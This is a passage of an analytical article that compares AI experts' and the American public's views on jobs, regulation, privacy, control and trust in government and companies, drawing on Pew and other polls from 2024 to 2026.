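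Pessimism about jobs is common in other countries too. In September 2026, Pew published a 37-country survey. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) summarizes it as showing pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the median share expecting fewer jobs was 46%, compared with 9% expecting more, 13% expecting little difference and 25% unsure. In the United States, 71% expected fewer jobs, behind only South Korea and Australia, both at 76%. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected job growth than job losses, by 27% to 26%, effectively a tie. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people were unsure than expected fewer jobs.

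People in richer countries were generally more likely to expect job losses. So were wealthier and better-educated people in many middle-income countries, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. TechSpot also reports that people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned about jobs, which is another reason to doubt that familiarity with AI alone makes people optimistic.

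Another international poll found the opposite pattern by income. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports the highest net concern about job losses in the Philippines, India and Indonesia, and some of the lowest in Estonia, Sweden and Norway. The two polls may have measured different things, since Pew asked what people expected to happen to the number of jobs in their country, while the other poll reported how concerned they were. A Swede might expect AI to eliminate jobs but count on finding another, while a worker in the Philippines might fear losing a job without a firm view of the national total.

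### What the evidence so far can settle

Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cites research indicating that AI causes far fewer job losses than people think. Employers have been hiring fewer young white-collar workers, but Axios points to reporting that remote work and a reluctance to train inexperienced staff may be part of the reason. Economists disagree about what comes next. McClain and Park note that many experts warn that AI threatens jobs, while others argue that it creates them.

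Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several US cities, so AI can do at least some of the work in Pew's driving question. This supports the experts' confidence in the technology more than it supports their prediction about truck drivers. Freight companies need trucks that can handle long routes and bad weather, permission to operate them, and someone to load and secure the cargo. Even if the technology works, companies may take many years to replace their trucks.

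Two years of evidence can't settle a prediction that runs until 2044. Companies may adopt AI slowly at first and cut jobs later, or early losses may give way to growth in new kinds of work. Even in 2044, counting jobs won't be enough to show who was right, because Pew asked what AI would lead to, and total employment also depends on population, immigration and the state of the economy. The people who answered "fewer jobs" could still be right if the United States has more jobs in 2044 than in 2024, since employment might have grown even more without AI.

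## Regulation, personal control and trust

Experts and the public disagreed about AI's effect on the country and on jobs, but they gave similar answers about regulation. Pew's question began, "Thinking about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States," and continued, "are you more concerned that the U.S. government will..." McClain and colleagues report these answers in their topline:

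| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Go too far regulating its use | 28% | 21% |
| Not go far enough regulating its use | 56% | 58% |
| Not sure | 16% | 21% |

McClain and colleagues swap the two "not sure" figures in the text of their report, giving 21% for the experts and 16% for the public. The topline figures must be right, because with the swapped figures the public's answers would add up to 95% and the experts' to 105%.

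The two-point difference between experts and the public in "not far enough" answers about regulation could easily be due to chance. Experts were somewhat more likely to worry about too much regulation, partly because fewer of them were unsure. Among people who chose a side, 67% of experts and 73% of the public worried more about too little regulation.

A person's answer depends on how much regulation they want and how much they expect. Someone who wants only light rules but expects none would probably say "not far enough." Someone who expects about the right amount of regulation has no suitable answer, because Pew offered no middle option.

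Pew did not ask whether people supported any particular law, a pause in AI development or a new AI regulator, so the 58% does not show majority support for any of these. Two people could both answer "not far enough" for different reasons. One might worry about privacy and want companies to get permission before they train AI on anyone's messages or photos. The other might worry that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon, and want the government to test the most powerful systems before companies release them. A strict privacy law would satisfy the first person but do almost nothing about the second person's worry. They might even oppose each other's proposals, since one way AI companies can catch a would-be attacker is by monitoring what users type.

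The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults in September 2026. About eight in ten thought protecting US workers and keeping AI under human control should be high priorities for the government (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held these views, and the parties also agreed about promoting innovation. They differed more over limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

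### Specific worries

Pew asked both groups how concerned they were about seven possible problems with AI. The table shows the share who were highly concerned, meaning "extremely" or "very" concerned, about six of them. Some totals may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Concern | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Use of AI to impersonate people | 65% | 78% |
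| Misuse of people's personal information | 59% | 70% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 52% | 58% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |

The gap between experts and the public was widest on the seventh concern, job loss. Experts were about as worried as the public about false information and bias, although they were far more hopeful about AI overall. The public's most common worry was impersonation, with 49% of adults "extremely" concerned about it, compared with 30% of experts.

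These worries call for different remedies. A law against impersonation would not make chatbots more accurate, and a privacy law would not stop a bank's software from treating applicants unfairly. Such worries probably explain many of the "not far enough" answers, but Pew did not publish figures linking the two. The list leaves out weapons and other catastrophic uses of AI, so it does not include the second imagined person's main worry.

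Concern about personal data was still widespread in February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of adults expected greater use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while only 3% expected it to become more secure.

### Whose views AI designers consider

Pew also asked how well the people who design AI take account of the experiences and views of six groups. Among experts, 75% said designers took men's views into account very or somewhat well, and 44% said the same of women's views. The figures were 73% for the views of White adults, 50% for those of Asian adults, 27% for those of Black adults and 25% for those of Hispanic adults.

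Half of the male experts thought designers took good account of women's views, compared with 27% of the female experts. The women were more likely than the men to say that designers took good account of men's views (86% compared with 73%). If the sample had included equal numbers of men and women, the overall expert figure for women's views would have been about 39% instead of 44%.

The public ranked the groups in much the same order, but about four in ten adults were unsure. The share of adults who said that designers took good account of each group was lower than in 2021 for all six groups. It fell from 51% to 42% for men and from 36% to 27% for women, so the gap stayed at 15 points. People seem to have lost some faith in AI designers generally, without coming to see women as more neglected relative to men.

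These opinions about designers do not show how AI systems treat each group. One expert Pew interviewed thought bias in AI systems came mainly from training data, which companies collect from an internet dominated by wealthy Western countries. If that is right, hiring a more varied group of designers would not help unless they also changed the data.

### Control over AI in people's own lives

In 2024, 55% of the public and 57% of experts said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives. Another 38% of experts were comfortable with the control they had, twice the public's 19%. The similarity in wanting more control is partly misleading, because 26% of the public was unsure, compared with 4% of experts. Among people who gave a definite answer, 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control.

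Among US adults, 59% said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, compared with 46% of experts. The gap may be because experts know better how to avoid AI or change its settings, or because they more often use it by choice.

People cannot easily control technology they don't notice. In Pew's surveys, 79% of experts said people in the United States interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of adults said they did so themselves. Many experts were probably thinking of AI that works in the background, such as the software that selects posts on social media. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2025, 76% of adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence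 that they could tell the difference.

By then, about six in ten adults wanted more control over AI in their own lives, 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were unsure. Pew's question did not specify what kind of control. Some people may want a switch that turns off AI features on their phones, while others may want the right to have a person review their job application. A company can offer the switch without a new law, but the right to human review might require one, because an applicant has little power to insist on it.

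### Confidence in the government and companies

In 2024, 62% of the public and 53% of experts had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Similar shares, 59% of the public and 55% of experts, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Very few people had a lot of confidence in either. For the government, only 7% of the public and 13% of experts had "a great deal" or "quite a bit."

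People can consistently want more regulation of AI and doubt the government's ability to regulate it. At least about a fifth of the public must have held both views, since 58% worried about too little regulation and 62% lacked confidence in the government. Some of them may have worried because they expected officials to be too weak or too slow to restrain companies. Letting AI companies regulate themselves would not have reassured most people either.

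People who think officials don't understand AI may also be wary of regulation, for fear that clumsy rules will block useful products. One university expert told Pew that members of Congress at hearings on AI "don't understand it at all," but still thought regulation was very important. An expert at a nonprofit wanted only limited rules, so that the United States could compete, but thought it "wild" to have no guardrails.

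Later polling suggests that distrust of companies adds to the demand for AI regulation. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) call this distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation, but do not say how strong the link is. In their October 2026 survey of 2,980 Americans, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centers, and 59% did not trust the national government at all on the same issue. People may judge companies differently on data centers than on AI itself.

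Some people may want a different kind of regulator. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans most trusted independent experts, outside the government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. Navigator also publishes advice on political messaging, so it may have an interest in how its results are used. An independent body would still need a law giving it power over companies, and someone would have to choose its members.

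### University and company experts

Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This 21-point gap is much wider than the eight-point gap between the same groups in their views of AI's effect on the country, and it is too large to be due to chance, even with so few company employees in the sample.

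Company employees may have seen safety work that outsiders don't know about. They also have reasons to think well of their employers, and people who distrust AI companies may avoid working for them. Pew's figures can't show which of these explanations apply. Still, about two in five company experts lacked confidence in companies, and one of them told Pew that responsibility carried too little weight in decisions about what to release and how quickly.

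The overall figure of 55% also depends on the large number of academics in the sample. If university and company experts counted equally, about 50% would lack confidence in companies, so it is unclear whether most experts in a more balanced sample would.

The two groups of experts differed less about the government. 56% of university experts and 48% of company experts lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

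### Party differences since the 2024 election

Both of Pew's surveys ended before the November 2024 presidential election. Among US adults, counting those who lean toward a party, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Republicans had less confidence in the government than Democrats did, but the parties had almost the same view of companies.

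Pew repeated the two confidence questions in February 2026, with Donald Trump, a Republican, in office. Gottfried and colleagues report these shares with little or no confidence:

| Group | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | 59% | 65% |

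Opinion changed more within each party than it did nationally. Lack of confidence in the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans, for an overall rise of only five points. Lack of confidence in companies did not change overall because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions by similar amounts.

The parties' reversal on trust in the government had already happened by March 2025, two months after Trump took office. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats then trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Among Democrats, 54% trusted the European Union to do so. Pew used a different question in that survey, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, but Republicans clearly trusted the United States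 more than Democrats did.

The speed of the change suggests that many people were judging the party in power more than the government's lasting ability to regulate technology. Some may also have been responding to the new administration's AI policies. The shift in views of companies is harder to explain, though people may have come to see large AI companies as allies of the administration.

Experts' confidence in the government may also have changed, since the 53% who lacked it were surveyed in 2024, shortly before the government's leadership changed.

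### Demand for regulation in 2026

The results Pew has published from its February and June 2026 surveys do not include the question about regulation going too far or not far enough. Other pollsters have asked similar questions. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 76% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Among daily AI users, 73% agreed. Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

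Comparing the 76% with Pew's 58% would exaggerate any increase, because Pew asked what the government *would* do and the newer question was about what it was already doing. Navigator's figures are better evidence of a rise, since its result was six points lower in December 2025. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want more regulation in both of these polls, as in Pew's 2024 survey, but majorities of both parties wanted it.

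In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were unsure. Labow reports nearly the same share saying "too quickly" in September, 64%, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. People who hold this view do not necessarily want the government to stop AI. Some may want a pause, and others may only want schools and employers to have more time to adapt.

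In the September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.
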